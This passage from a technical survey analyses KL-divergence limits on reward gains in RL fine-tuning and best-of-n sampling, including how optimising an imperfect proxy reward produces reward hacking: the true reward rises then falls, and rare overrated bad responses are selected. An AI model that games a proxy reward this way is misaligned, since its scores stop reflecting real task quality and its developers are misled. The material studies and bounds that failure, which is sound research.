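PPO's clipping is also relative to the latest policy, since it compares each token's probability with its probability under the policy that generated the current batch. If every ratio stayed between 0.8 and 1.2, the KL divergence from one update would be at most 0.020 nats per token, or 10 nats over a response of 500 tokens. After 100 updates, a token's probability could have grown by a factor of 1.2¹⁰⁰, about 83 million, as long as it remained below 1. Ratios can also leave this range in a single update, because clipping only removes the incentive to push them further out.

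GRPO uses the same clipping. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) explains that GRPO adds the KL penalty towards the original model as a separate term. The penalty is therefore the only part of the objective that refers to the original model, and DAPO and several later recipes leave it out. *iGRPO* (2026) finds that several small coefficients bring only marginal gains, and sets the coefficient to zero to save computation. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) reports that the penalty had no noticeable effect on success rates during training. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) also sets the penalty's weight to zero by default.

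These comparisons measure task performance under particular settings and do not show that divergence from the original model is harmless or small. *CARE-RFT* (2026) finds that models trained without the penalty improved more on a mathematics benchmark, but those trained with it kept more of their factual accuracy and calibration (the match between confidence and correctness). It attributes the smaller gains to the penalty on a token growing without limit as the token's probability under the reference approaches zero, which discourages unfamiliar reasoning. For a whole response, though, learning to produce even rare successes requires only modest divergence on the frontier. If a penalty prevents a model from learning to produce them, the coefficient may be too high, or the optimiser may be making changes that increase divergence without improving reward.

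Long training runs give some idea of how far policies drift. *Beyond the Stability-Exploration Dilemma* (2026) follows GRPO for 1,000 steps and describes collapses in which the model's outputs suddenly become much more random. In its runs, the model's probabilities for the prompts moved about ten times as far from the reference, in KL, as its probabilities for responses. The drift on prompts does not enter the reward bound, because the model does not choose its prompts, but it indicates how much else training changes in the network.

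*Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) compares three GRPO runs intended to reduce a model's sycophancy, its tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In the first run, the divergence from the reference rose steadily, the responses became extremely short, and training collapsed after an early rise in reward. The second run imposed a minimum length, which kept the divergence almost flat and close to zero. The third run, a further revision, had the strongest growth in reward. The run that moved furthest from the original model was therefore the least successful. Its divergence came from shortening the responses, which counts towards the KL budget whether or not it raises the reward.

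## How close best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning come to the limit

Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest reward, without changing the model's parameters. Its KL divergence from that policy and its gain in reward therefore follow from formulas for the largest of n random numbers. No such formulas exist for policies trained with reinforcement learning, so researchers have to measure how far these policies fall below the limit.

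### The divergence of best-of-n sampling

Mroueh derives the divergence by replacing rewards with exponential variables. To produce a random number with the same distribution as the reward, draw an exponential variable with mean 1 and apply a suitable increasing function to it. Increasing functions preserve order, so the highest of n rewards is that function applied to the largest of n exponential variables. A single exponential variable has density e^(−x), and the largest of n has density n(1 − e^(−x))^(n−1) · e^(−x). The ratio of the two densities is

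n·u^(n−1), where u = 1 − e^(−x)

Here u is the fraction of reference responses that score lower. If rewards are continuous and never tie, n·u^(n−1) is also the factor by which best-of-n changes a response's probability. Under the best-of-n policy π_n, the average of log u is −1/n, so averaging the logarithm of the ratio gives

KL(π_n‖π_ref) = log n + (n − 1)·(−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

This is 1.403 nats for n = 10 and 3.615 nats for n = 100. For large n it is about one nat less than log n, and each tenfold increase in n adds about 2.3 nats.

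Mroueh also gives the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(π_ref‖π_n) = n − 1 − log n, which is 94.4 nats for n = 100. It is large because best-of-n almost never returns a mediocre response. With n = 100, the median response is about 6 × 10²⁷ times rarer than under π_ref. If the reward is normally distributed, the tilted policy with the same KL(π‖π_ref) makes that response only 37 times rarer. The two policies can still have similar reward gains, because both put nearly all their probability on high-scoring responses.

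When rewards tie, the formula is only an upper bound, because the increasing function then maps different exponential values to the same reward. By the data-processing inequality, applying the same function to two random quantities cannot increase the divergence between their distributions, and in this case the divergence falls. Mroueh's proof also requires responses with the same reward to keep their relative probabilities, as they do if best-of-n breaks ties at random. Ahmad Beirami and colleagues had already proved the upper bound for finitely many responses with distinct rewards. Earlier papers, including the one by Gao and colleagues, used the formula as an equality.

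In the three-response example, best-of-100 almost always returns C, the best response, which the reference policy gives 10% of the time. Its divergence is 2.302 nats, but the formula gives 3.615. The error is similar for a right-or-wrong reward when the reference policy succeeds 1% of the time. Best-of-100 then succeeds 63% of the time, at a divergence of 2.27 nats. Ties are rare in long free-form text, so the formula should be accurate there. For short answers, the formula's value can be much too high but is never too low, so an upper bound on the gain that uses it remains valid.

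### How much of the possible gain best-of-n achieves

For a sub-Gaussian reward, putting the divergence into the square-root bound gives

G ≤ σ√( 2·(log n − (n − 1)/n) )

This refines the classical bound of σ√(2 log n) on the average of the largest of n sub-Gaussian variables. For n = 10, the classical bound is 2.146σ and the new one is 1.675σ. The table compares the new bound with the actual gain for a normal reward.

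| n | KL(π_n‖π_ref), in nats | Ceiling, in units of σ | Actual gain, in units of σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.193 | 0.622 | 0.564 |
| 10 | 1.403 | 1.675 | 1.539 |
| 100 | 3.615 | 2.689 | 2.508 |
| 10,000 | 8.210 | 4.052 | 3.852 |

When the reward is normally distributed, the ceiling is the exact frontier, so best-of-n falls 5% to 9% short only because it is not a tilted policy. For other rewards, the shortfall depends mainly on the upper tail of the reward distribution. The next table shows best-of-n's gain as a share of the largest gain possible at the same divergence.

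| Reward under the reference policy | n = 2 | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant minus an exponential variable | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Uniform | 95% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Normal | 91% | 92% | 93% | 95% |
| Exponential | 66% | 71% | 76% | 82% |

*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) identified the special case in the first row. Tilting weights a response by exp(t·r), and best-of-n weights it by u^(n−1), or exp((n − 1)·log u). The two weights agree, up to normalisation, when r = b + c·log u for constants b and c, with t = (n − 1)/c. Because −log u is exponentially distributed, such a reward has a maximum of b and a long lower tail. Balasundaram and Rameshwar prove that, when rewards never tie, best-of-n is exactly a tilted policy only for rewards of this form. They also show that in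 a version with d equally likely responses, the two policies differ by about n/(8(n − 2)d²) nats. For n = 10 and d = 100, the difference is less than 0.00002 nats.

Best-of-n is also on the frontier for every n with a right-or-wrong reward, where many answers tie. It raises the success rate from p to 1 − (1 − p)^n without changing the relative probabilities among the correct answers or among the wrong ones, and tilting has the same effect. Monteiro Paes and colleagues cite a result by Claudio Mayrink Verdun and colleagues that best-of-n cannot reach the frontier at finite n. Given these exceptions, that result must depend on the type of reward.

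Best-of-n is also inefficient when divergence is averaged over prompts. Without ties, it has the same divergence on every prompt, while the best policy diverges more on prompts where the reward varies more. Suppose the reward is normal on every prompt, with a standard deviation of 1 on half of them and 0.1 on the rest. Best-of-100 then gains 1.38 on average, but a policy with the same average divergence could gain 1.91.

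### Very large n

Joy Qiping Yang and colleagues proved in 2024 that best-of-n and the tilted policy become more similar as responses made of independent tokens get longer. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extended this to text whose tokens depend on earlier ones. They modeled the text as a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one, though a state can include a window of earlier tokens. The total reward is a sum of scores for consecutive pairs of states. They proved that KL(π_n‖π_t)/m tends to zero as the number of tokens m grows, given a budget of δ nats per token and n = exp(mδ).

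By a large-deviations estimate, the probability that a reference response averages at least s units of reward per token falls roughly like exp(−m·J(s)), where J(s) is the smallest divergence per token that raises the average to s. The best of exp(mδ) responses therefore typically reaches the s for which J(s) = δ, which is also the highest average that a budget of δ nats per token allows.

The theorem covers values of n far beyond practical use. At 0.1 nats per token, a response of 100 tokens needs n of about 22,000, and one of 500 tokens needs about 5 × 10²¹. The result also depends on dividing the divergence by m, the number of tokens. With a normally distributed reward, the divergence of best-of-n from the tilted policy with the same KL budget is 0.23 nats at n = 10, 0.49 at n = 100 and 0.81 at n = 10,000. This total keeps growing, but so slowly that the divergence per token approaches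 zero as responses get longer.

Mroueh offers a bound on this divergence for finite n, with rewards between −M and M and n = exp(ε):

KL(π_n‖π_t) ≤ √(2π) · M·t·(exp(2Mt) − 1) · exp(−ε/2)

The last factor shrinks as the budget ε grows, but t also grows. A tilted policy's divergence is at most 2Mt, so exp(2Mt) is at least exp(ε). The bound as a whole therefore increases with the budget, so it does not show that the two policies converge.

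### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n, which Verdun and colleagues introduced in 2025, also draws n reference responses, but then picks one at random with probabilities proportional to exp(t·r). Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, describe its limits. At t = 0 it returns an ordinary reference response, and as t grows it becomes ordinary best-of-n. If t stays fixed and n grows, it approaches the tilted policy π_t instead. The factor by which it changes the probability of a response y is the average of

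n·exp(t·r(y)) / ( exp(t·r(y)) + sum of exp(t·r) over n − 1 other reference responses )

Because y's own weight appears in the denominator, this factor is never more than n, however high the reward of y.

*Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) proves that soft best-of-n never diverges further from the reference than the tilted policy with the same t. In the three-response example with t = 1, its divergence is therefore at most 0.297 nats for every n. With n = 2, it improves the expected reward by 0.188 at a divergence of 0.037 nats, where the frontier is 0.191. An earlier bound on the divergence by Aminian and colleagues, for rewards between 0 and R, is log(n/(1 + (n − 1)·exp(−tR))). It gives 0.57 nats for n = 2 and approaches 2 nats as n grows, because it accounts for the range of the reward but not for how likely high rewards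 are.

Soft best-of-n can come arbitrarily close to the frontier if it draws enough samples. With a normally distributed reward, ordinary best-of-10 gains 1.539σ at a divergence of 1.403 nats. Soft best-of-n with t = 1.675/σ approaches a gain of 1.675σ at the same divergence, but only when n is much larger than 10. According to Phan and colleagues, Verdun's team proved that the divergence of the tilted policy from soft best-of-n falls in proportion to 1/n.

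### Estimating the frontier from reference samples

Reweighting a set of reference responses can also trace the frontier. Take m responses to a prompt, with rewards r_1 to r_m, and give each one the weight ω_i = exp(t·r_i) / Σ_j exp(t·r_j). Then

estimated gain = Σ_i ω_i·r_i − average of the r_i

estimated KL = Σ_i ω_i·log(m·ω_i)

Varying t gives the whole curve. Monteiro Paes and colleagues write the second estimate in an algebraically equivalent form, t·Σ_i ω_i·r_i minus the logarithm of the average of exp(t·r_i).

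Their estimator for the change in a second score r′, based on the covariance identity, has a mistake in its printed definition. The joint term averages r·exp(r′/λ), but their theorem and proof require r′·exp(r/λ). If r′ equals 1 for every response, it cannot change, yet the printed formula predicts a fall of 0.37 in the three-response example with λ = 1. The mistake has no effect when r and r′ are the same reward, as in the frontier experiments, but anyone using the printed definition to compare two rewards would get wrong answers.

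The limit is hard to estimate at large KL budgets, because reweighting m responses cannot represent a divergence above log m. The maximum is 6.91 nats for 1,000 responses and 9.21 for 10,000. Phan and colleagues cite a result by Sourav Chatterjee and Persi Diaconis that reweighting generally needs about exp(KL) responses, which at 20 nats is about 485 million per prompt.

The estimated frontier is also too low on average at every budget. For a budget ε, the highest estimated mean reward is the minimum over t of (ε + log of the sample average of exp(t·r))/t. The logarithm of a sample average is, on average, below the logarithm of the true average, and taking the minimum over t lowers the result further. With 10,000 draws of a normal reward, the estimated gain is at most 3.85σ on average, while the true frontier at 9.21 nats is 4.29σ. Monteiro Paes and colleagues see this bias in their data.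 Their curves from 10 or 100 responses are too low and stop too early, while the curves from 1,000 and 10,000 responses nearly coincide over most of the range.

At a fixed t, the KL estimate can be too high or too low. Phan and colleagues prove that on average it exceeds the true divergence of π_t by less than log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, for any sample size and any reward for which that divergence is finite. Their numerical search suggests that the largest average excess is nearer 0.15 nats. Underestimates have no similar limit, because the estimate from 10,000 responses is at most log 10,000 ≈ 9.21 nats, even if the true divergence is 20 nats. The estimate's average value is also an upper bound on the divergence of soft best-of-n with n = m. In their experiments, averaging the estimate over 16 independent sets of responses was enough for a reliable upper bound.

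A policy's measured gain has sampling error too, so it can exceed the ceiling by chance. Under Mroueh's finite-sample theorem, with m responses from each policy and any positive margin t₀, the measured gain of a tilted policy with t above 1 is at most

σ√(2·KL) + (D_t − KL)/t + 2t₀

with probability at least 1 − exp(−m·t₀²/(2σ²)) − exp(−m(t − 1)t₀). D_t is the Rényi divergence of order t. For a normal reward with σ = 1, t = 2, m = 100 and t₀ = 0.3, this puts the measured gain below 3.6 with 98.9% probability. The true gain is 2, and a direct calculation shows that the measured one would exceed 2.33 only 1% of the time.

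### Four methods against the estimated frontier

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* found that reward rises nearly linearly with √KL, but this does not show how efficient the training was. If the reward is normally distributed, a policy that achieved only half the possible gain at every KL budget would also produce a straight line, so judging efficiency requires comparing the line's height with the frontier.

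Monteiro Paes and colleagues made this comparison on two tasks. In the first, a one-billion-parameter Pythia model summarised Reddit posts, and a reward model of the same size scored the summaries. In the second, the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr answered prompts designed to elicit harmful replies, and a reward model trained on human safety preferences scored the answers. They estimated the frontier from 10,000 reference responses per prompt, with λ between 0.01 and 10, and ran best-of-n with n up to 10,000. They estimated the divergence of best-of-n with a method by Beirami and colleagues instead of the simple formula.

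The trained policies came from PPO, GRPO and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. The table gives the highest gain within the KL range that the estimated frontier covers, taken across all runs for the trained policies.

| | Safety (up to 9.14 nats) | Summarisation (up to 7.96 nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated frontier | 2.764 | 0.387 |
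| Best-of-n | 2.722 | 0.385 |
| GRPO | 2.117 (13 runs) | 0.282 (15 runs) |
| PPO | 2.084 (13 runs) | 0.214 (15 runs) |
| DPO | 1.690 (18 runs) | 0.218 (18 runs) |

GRPO reached 77% of the frontier's highest gain on safety and 73% on summarisation. These percentages may compare gains at different divergences, because the frontier is highest at the end of the range and a run may have peaked well before that. At equal divergence, the plotted curves show all three trained methods substantially below the frontier at every budget tested. The estimated frontier is too low on average, so the true gap is probably somewhat larger.

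At the upper end of the range, best-of-n agrees with the frontier partly because the frontier is estimated from 10,000 responses. No reweighting of those responses can have a higher average reward than the best of them, and the gain of that best response is, on average, the gain of best-of-10,000. The agreement at moderate budgets is stronger evidence, because best-of-100 uses at most 3.6 nats, and 10,000 responses estimate the frontier well in that range. The agreement at moderate budgets also suggests that these rewards do not have long upper tails, because with an exponential tail best-of-100 would reach only 76% of the frontier.

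The results for individual trained methods are less certain than the overall gap. On summarisation, the team left the two best PPO runs out of its main comparison because they were too noisy, and the next best gained 0.187. The team also repeated PPO and GRPO with five random seeds and reported the area under each curve of gain against KL. The area ranged from 4.8 to 5.1 for PPO on safety and from 1.7 to 2.4 on summarisation. The summarisation figures are hard to reconcile with the table, because a PPO policy that gained 0.214 over the whole range of 7.96 nats would have an area of only 1.70.

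### Why the trained policies fall short

Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest two possible causes and leave a fuller explanation to later work. One is that training draws far fewer responses per prompt than best-of-n does. Their GRPO runs provide little support for this within the range they tried. On safety, raising the number of responses per prompt from 16 to 64 with the other listed settings fixed changed the highest gain from 2.066 to 2.083. On summarisation, going from 8 to 16 changed the highest gain from 0.276 to 0.273. Two safety runs with identical listed settings differed more, with gains of 2.104 and 1.909. Still, 64 is far below 10,000, so much larger numbers might help.

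The other suggested explanation for the gap between reinforcement learning and best-of-n is that the reward is miscalibrated. Monteiro Paes and colleagues cite Ananth Balashankar and colleagues, who found that explicitly calibrating the reward can close the gap.

The KL penalty does not explain the gap. In the safety runs with PPO, λ was at most 0.05, so a policy at the end of the estimated frontier would have a penalised objective of at least 2.764 − 0.05 · 9.14 = 2.31. The optimum is at least that high. No PPO policy within the measured range gained more than 2.084, even before subtracting the penalty, so each fell short of the optimum of its own objective by more than 0.2. Either the optimiser failed to find better policies or the network could not represent them.

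Both are plausible, since a network cannot adjust each response separately and training can increase the divergence through changes that don't raise the reward. Best-of-n avoids both problems because it uses the reward model to choose among complete responses for every prompt, whereas a trained policy has to produce good responses without the reward model. DPO is at a further disadvantage in this comparison because its training doesn't use the reward measured in the evaluation.

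The advantage of best-of-n requires more computation. Near the upper end of the range, it needs almost 10,000 responses and as many reward-model evaluations for each prompt, which Monteiro Paes and colleagues consider impractical for deployment. A trained policy needs only one response. Some developers combine the two approaches by training a model to imitate best-of-n. Aminian and colleagues cite Llama 2, whose developers fine-tuned it further on best-of-n outputs.

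## What the bounds say when the reward is an imperfect proxy

Developers usually optimise a proxy reward because the true reward, such as what people would prefer after careful thought, is impractical to obtain for every response. The bounds hold for any function of the response, so they apply separately to the proxy reward, the true reward and the difference between them, all at the same KL divergence.

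### Three gains from one update

Write r(y) for the proxy reward, v(y) for the true reward and e(y) = r(y) − v(y) for the proxy's error. An update changes the average of each, and the changes add up:

G_r = G_v + G_e

Suppose the error is sub-Gaussian under π_ref with variance proxy σ_e². By the two-sided square-root bound, its average can rise or fall by at most σ_e√(2ε), so

G_v ≥ G_r − σ_e√(2ε)

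This is the error-shift bound. The true reward can also improve by at most σ_v√(2ε), whatever the proxy. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, states a version of the error-shift bound for bounded errors, where σ_e can safely be set to half the width of the errors' range. Wahi also points out that a constant error, for which σ_e is zero, does no harm because it leaves the ranking of responses unchanged.

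In the three-response example, suppose the proxy scores B at 3 instead of 1 and scores A and C correctly. The error is then either 0 or 2, so σ_e = 1 is valid. The table shows the results of tilting the reference policy by this proxy.

| t | KL(π‖π_ref), in nats | Proxy gain | Guaranteed true gain | Actual true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.237 | 0.965 | 0.277 | 0.352 |
| 1 | 0.659 | 1.555 | 0.408 | 0.519 |
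| 2 | 1.041 | 1.843 | 0.400 | 0.538 |
| 4 | 1.173 | 1.894 | 0.362 | 0.506 |
| limit | 1.204 | 1.900 | 0.348 | 0.500 |

The true gain peaks at about 0.55, near t = 1.5, and then falls slightly while the proxy gain keeps rising. The guarantee stays positive throughout, but tilting by the true reward would gain about 1.08 at 1.041 nats, twice as much as tilting by the proxy.

### When the bound guarantees an improvement

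The true reward must rise if the proxy gain exceeds σ_e√(2ε), where σ_e is the standard deviation of the proxy's error and ε is the KL budget. If the proxy is normally distributed with standard deviation σ_r and the policy is on its frontier, the true reward rises by at least (σ_r − σ_e)√(2ε). This lower bound is positive at every budget if σ_e is less than σ_r. For a policy that achieves only three quarters of the frontier's proxy gain, σ_e must be below 0.75σ_r to guarantee an improvement.

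When the guaranteed gain is zero or negative, the bound does not show whether the true reward rose or fell. This happens when the error is large, when the optimiser gains little proxy reward for the KL divergence it uses, or when the proxy gain has levelled off while the divergence keeps growing. The argument depends only on the upper tail of the error, where the proxy overrates responses. If that tail is heavy, a KL budget gives no guarantee, for the reason Kwa and colleagues identified.

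Optimising a proxy can lower the true reward even when the proxy's average error is small. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a proxy whose only errors are on rare bad responses. Suppose that 0.1% of reference responses are bad, with a true reward of −1 compared with 0 for the rest, and that the proxy scores the bad ones at 1 and the others at 0. The error has a standard deviation of 0.063, and a sample of 1,000 reference responses has a 37% chance of containing no bad ones. Yet at a KL divergence of 1 nat, the policy with the highest proxy reward gives bad responses 22% of the time, which raises the proxy reward by 0.22 and lowers the true reward by the same amount.

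Using the standard deviation for σ_e here would give a false guarantee of a 0.13 improvement. The smallest valid σ_e is 0.54, and with that value the bound allows a loss of up to 0.54.

Dandapanthula and colleagues also bound the loss in the penalised objective, E_π[v] − λ·KL(π‖π_ref), from tilting by r instead of v. The loss is at most t/2 times the variance of the error under whatever distribution supplied the labelled responses, times a coverage factor. The coverage factor is the largest ratio of a response's probability under any policy on the path between the two tilted policies to its probability under the labelling distribution. In the example, when the labels come from the reference policy, the variance is tiny but the coverage factor can reach 1,000.

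They therefore choose the responses to label from an "envelope", which starts from the policy optimised against the current proxy and gives its rarer responses more weight. In their experiments on clinical notes and on sycophancy, correcting the proxy with these labels reduced reward hacking (raising the score without doing the task better), but correcting it with labels on responses from the reference policy did not. The method assumes that the proxy is already fairly close to the true reward, which developers usually cannot verify.

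Some errors that enlarge σ_e do little harm. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that in policy-gradient training, a response whose proxy score is below the policy's initial average generally does not gain probability. A wrong score for such a response therefore does little damage, unless the response is among the best by the true reward.

### Independent normal errors

Suppose that the true reward and the error are independent and normally distributed under π_ref. Tilting by r multiplies probabilities by exp(t·v) · exp(t·e), so it tilts the two quantities separately with the same t. Their means rise by t·Var(v) and t·Var(e), and the true reward receives a fixed share of the proxy gain:

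G_v = G_r · Var(v) / (Var(v) + Var(e))

The divergence is t²(Var(v) + Var(e))/2, which gives

G_v = √(2ε) · Var(v) / √(Var(v) + Var(e))

The true gain keeps growing like √ε no matter how noisy the proxy is. The table is for a KL budget of 2 nats and a true reward with variance 1.

| Standard deviation of the error | True share of the proxy gain | Proxy gain | Guaranteed true gain | Actual true gain |
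|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 2.236 | 1.236 | 1.789 |
| 1 | 50% | 2.828 | 0.828 | 1.414 |
| 2 | 20% | 4.472 | 0.472 | 0.894 |

The guarantee is too low partly because it depends on the units of the proxy. Multiplying r by a positive constant changes neither the ranking nor the frontier policies, but it changes the error r − v. In the third row, doubling the proxy before subtracting the true reward raises the guarantee from 0.828 to 1.18, and larger multiples bring it arbitrarily close to 1.414. This works only for a policy exactly on the proxy's frontier, because the multiplier also magnifies any shortfall from the frontier.

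Gao and colleagues derive the same share by showing that the average true reward of responses with a given proxy score is a linear function of that score, with slope Var(v)/(Var(v) + Var(e)). The result therefore applies to best-of-n sampling and any other method that changes the probabilities of responses based only on their proxy scores. They also show that the result holds approximately when the error is confined to a narrow interval.

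If the error is normal and independent of the true reward, the slope of the average true reward at a given proxy score is the variance of the true reward at that score divided by Var(e), which is never negative. This holds for any distribution of the true reward. Best-of-n's true reward can therefore decline only if the error is non-normal or depends on the true reward.

The true reward can fall as the number of samples grows if the proxy's error is independent of the true reward but not normal. Suppose the true reward is normal with variance 1, and the proxy independently adds 10 to one response in 1,000. A set of 100 samples rarely contains such a response, and best-of-100 has a true gain of about 2.3. A set of 3,000 usually contains only a few, and because the selected response is then one of those few, the gain drops to about 0.9. With 10,000 samples there are more responses with the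 bonus to select from, and the gain recovers to about 1.5.

By contrast, the tilted policy's true gain with the same proxy never falls as t rises, provided that the error is independent of the true reward and has a finite cumulant generating function ψ. The gain is ψ_v′(t), where ψ_v is the cumulant generating function of the true reward, and does not otherwise depend on the error's distribution. In the example the true gain is t, but most of the divergence comes from tilting toward the bonus. Raising the true gain from 0.5 to 1 increases the divergence from 0.6 to 6.9 nats. For tilted policies with finite ψ, then, only dependence between the error and the true reward can explain a decline in true gain.

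### The rise and fall of the gold reward

Gao and colleagues measured such a decline in 2022. Human judgements were too expensive for the experiment, so the team used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the true reward. In each of 100,000 pairs of responses, they labelled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They used 90,000 of these pairs to train proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, then optimised a GPT-3 policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy.

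The gold reward first rose and then fell, with both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Writing d for √KL(π‖π_ref), the team fitted these curves:

Best-of-n: G_v = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: G_v = d(α − β log d)

The first formula peaks at d = α/(2β) and the second at d = exp(α/β − 1). The team chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, a KL divergence of about 6 nats. It correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so their gold reward declined later and more slowly. Proxies of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

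Neither formula can hold at every divergence. The reinforcement-learning curve has infinite slope at d = 0, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge, so near zero it exceeds the bound of σ_v√2 · d on the gain in gold reward. The best-of-n curve eventually falls in proportion to d², but the same bound limits losses to σ_v√2 · d, so the formula must fail by the time βd − α exceeds σ_v√2. Extrapolating it to very large divergences would overstate the loss.

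Reinforcement learning needed more divergence than best-of-n both to improve the gold reward and to harm it. The two methods looked much more alike when the team compared them at equal proxy reward, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold reward. Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given divergence but did not measurably raise the gold reward, so its effect resembled stopping training early. The team warned that this finding could be sensitive to the training settings. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold reward and gained less, but peaked at almost the same divergence.

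Since independent normal noise cannot produce a decline, Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to the proxy's behaviour outside its training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping, and its error then depends on the kind of response. The experiment does not cover another source of error, the difference between what human labellers choose and what people want.

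*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) describes the rise and fall as inevitable for a broad class of methods that includes best-of-n. The normal example shows that this cannot be true of every imperfect proxy. According to Wahi's summary, the paper's analysis also allows steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by recovery, depending on the conditions.

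### Transferring the bound to the true reward

Mroueh looks for an upper bound on the true gain of a policy that optimises the proxy. Let π_t be the reference policy tilted by r, let π*_t be the one tilted by v with the same t, and let ψ_r and ψ_v be the two cumulant generating functions. For π_t, the proxy gain minus λ·KL is exactly λ·ψ_r(t), while the true gain minus λ·KL is at most λ·ψ_v(t). Subtracting gives

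G_v(π_t) ≤ G_r(π_t) − λ·[ψ_r(t) − ψ_v(t)]

The bracket equals the logarithm of the average, under π*_t, of exp(t(e − ē)), where ē is the mean error under π_ref. It is large when the proxy overrates the responses that are truly good. Mroueh then assumes that λ times the bracket is at least δ·KL(π*_t‖π_ref) for some positive δ, and that the proxy reward is sub-Gaussian with variance proxy σ². The result is

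G_v(π_t) ≤ σ√(2·KL(π_t‖π_ref)) − δ·KL(π*_t‖π_ref)

If the second term overtakes the first, the true reward must be lower than under the reference policy. Mroueh offers this as an explanation for the decline that Gao and colleagues observed. But the assumption that overestimation grows at least in proportion to the divergence already supplies most of that explanation. With independent normal errors, for instance, the largest δ that satisfies the assumption is Var(e)/(t·Var(v)), which shrinks towards zero as t grows, so no single δ works at every tilt strength. The assumption is also hard to check because it concerns the optimal policy for the true reward, and developers do not have that policy.

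For best-of-n, Mroueh instead assumes that the proxy is wrong by at most η on every response. The true gain is then at most

σ√( 2·(log n − (n − 1)/n) ) + 2η·TV_n, where TV_n = n^(−1/(n−1)) − n^(−n/(n−1))

TV_n, which bounds the total variation distance between best-of-n and the reference policy, is 0.697 for n = 10 and 0.945 for n = 100. Because the error term is positive, this upper bound alone cannot show that the true reward falls.

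The same reasoning gives a more useful lower bound, G_v ≥ G_r − 2η·TV_n. For a normal proxy with standard deviation 1 and η = 0.5, best-of-100 has a proxy gain of 2.51 and a true gain of at least 1.56. The error-shift bound with σ_e = 0.5 guarantees only 1.16. The loss never exceeds 2η, however large n is. However, a single response that the proxy badly overrates is enough to break the assumption of bounded error, even if the reference policy almost never produces that response.

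*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) makes a related criticism, that Mroueh's paper and other analyses of reward and KL do not guarantee good performance when the proxy differs from the true reward. Aminian and colleagues measure error by (1/t)·log E_ref[exp(t·e²)], which is close to the mean squared error for small t and approaches the largest squared error as t grows. They find that soft best-of-n reduces over-optimisation, especially when the proxy is poor.

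### The loss from proxy error

Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive an exact formula for how much true reward is lost by tilting with the proxy. Let w_v and w_r be the factors by which tilting with the true reward and with the proxy changes a response's probability. Applying the covariance identity to both policies and subtracting gives

E_{π*_t}[v] − E_{π_t}[v] = Cov_ref(v, w_v − w_r)

The proxy's factor w_r equals w_v multiplied by a constant and by exp(t·e), where e is the error. Because e is in the exponent, Monteiro Paes and colleagues conclude that the loss grows exponentially with the size of the error and with 1/λ.

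The formula is correct, but the loss need not grow exponentially. In the example where the proxy overrates B, the loss is 0.045 at t = 1, 0.549 at t = 2 and 0.938 at t = 4, and it approaches 1. At t = 0.5 the loss is −0.092, so the proxy leads to a higher true reward. The proxy's inflated score for B moves the policy 0.237 nats from the reference, whereas the true reward moves it only 0.068 nats.

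With an independent error, the loss at equal λ is zero for every λ, because tilting raises the true reward by ψ_v′(t) with or without the error. But the error increases the divergence needed for the same true gain, which a comparison at equal λ does not show. Comparing at equal divergence is therefore more relevant for a developer with a fixed KL budget.

The paper's exponential claim fits better with a second result, an upper bound on the difference in true reward between the policies tilted by any two bounded rewards. The bound is the standard deviation of v, times the root-mean-square difference between the two rewards, times a constant that can be as large as t·exp(2tR), where R is the largest absolute reward. In the example, with R = 3 and t = 1, the bound is 296, although the true reward only ranges from 0 to 2. The bound is mainly useful for showing that, at a fixed λ, the loss disappears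 as the proxy becomes accurate.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues use it this way to study ensembles, which average the scores of several reward models. If the models are independent draws from some distribution, such as training runs with different random seeds, the policy's true reward converges at a rate of 1/√n, for n models, to the value it would have if the policy used the distribution's mean reward. The loss therefore approaches zero as the ensemble grows if the mean reward equals the true reward, but averaging doesn't remove a bias that the models share.

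The normal example shows how much an ensemble can help. Suppose the true reward has variance 1, and each reward model's error has a shared part and a separate part, each with variance 0.5. With one model, the true reward rises by 50% as much as the proxy. Averaging five models raises this share to 62.5%, and no number of models can raise it above 66.7%. At a KL divergence of 2 nats, the true reward gain is 1.41 with one model and 1.58 with five, and it cannot exceed 1.63 however many are averaged. Models fine-tuned from the same base model are likely to share errors, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues use this to explain why ensembles reduced reward hacking in earlier experiments but did not eliminate it. They did not run their own experiments on ensembles.

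### How the useful budget grows with data

A proxy trained on more comparisons should support a larger KL budget. Gao and colleagues varied the amount of data but found no clean formula for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a budget of ε nats (K in their paper), the achievable true gain grows like

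√min(log M, ε)

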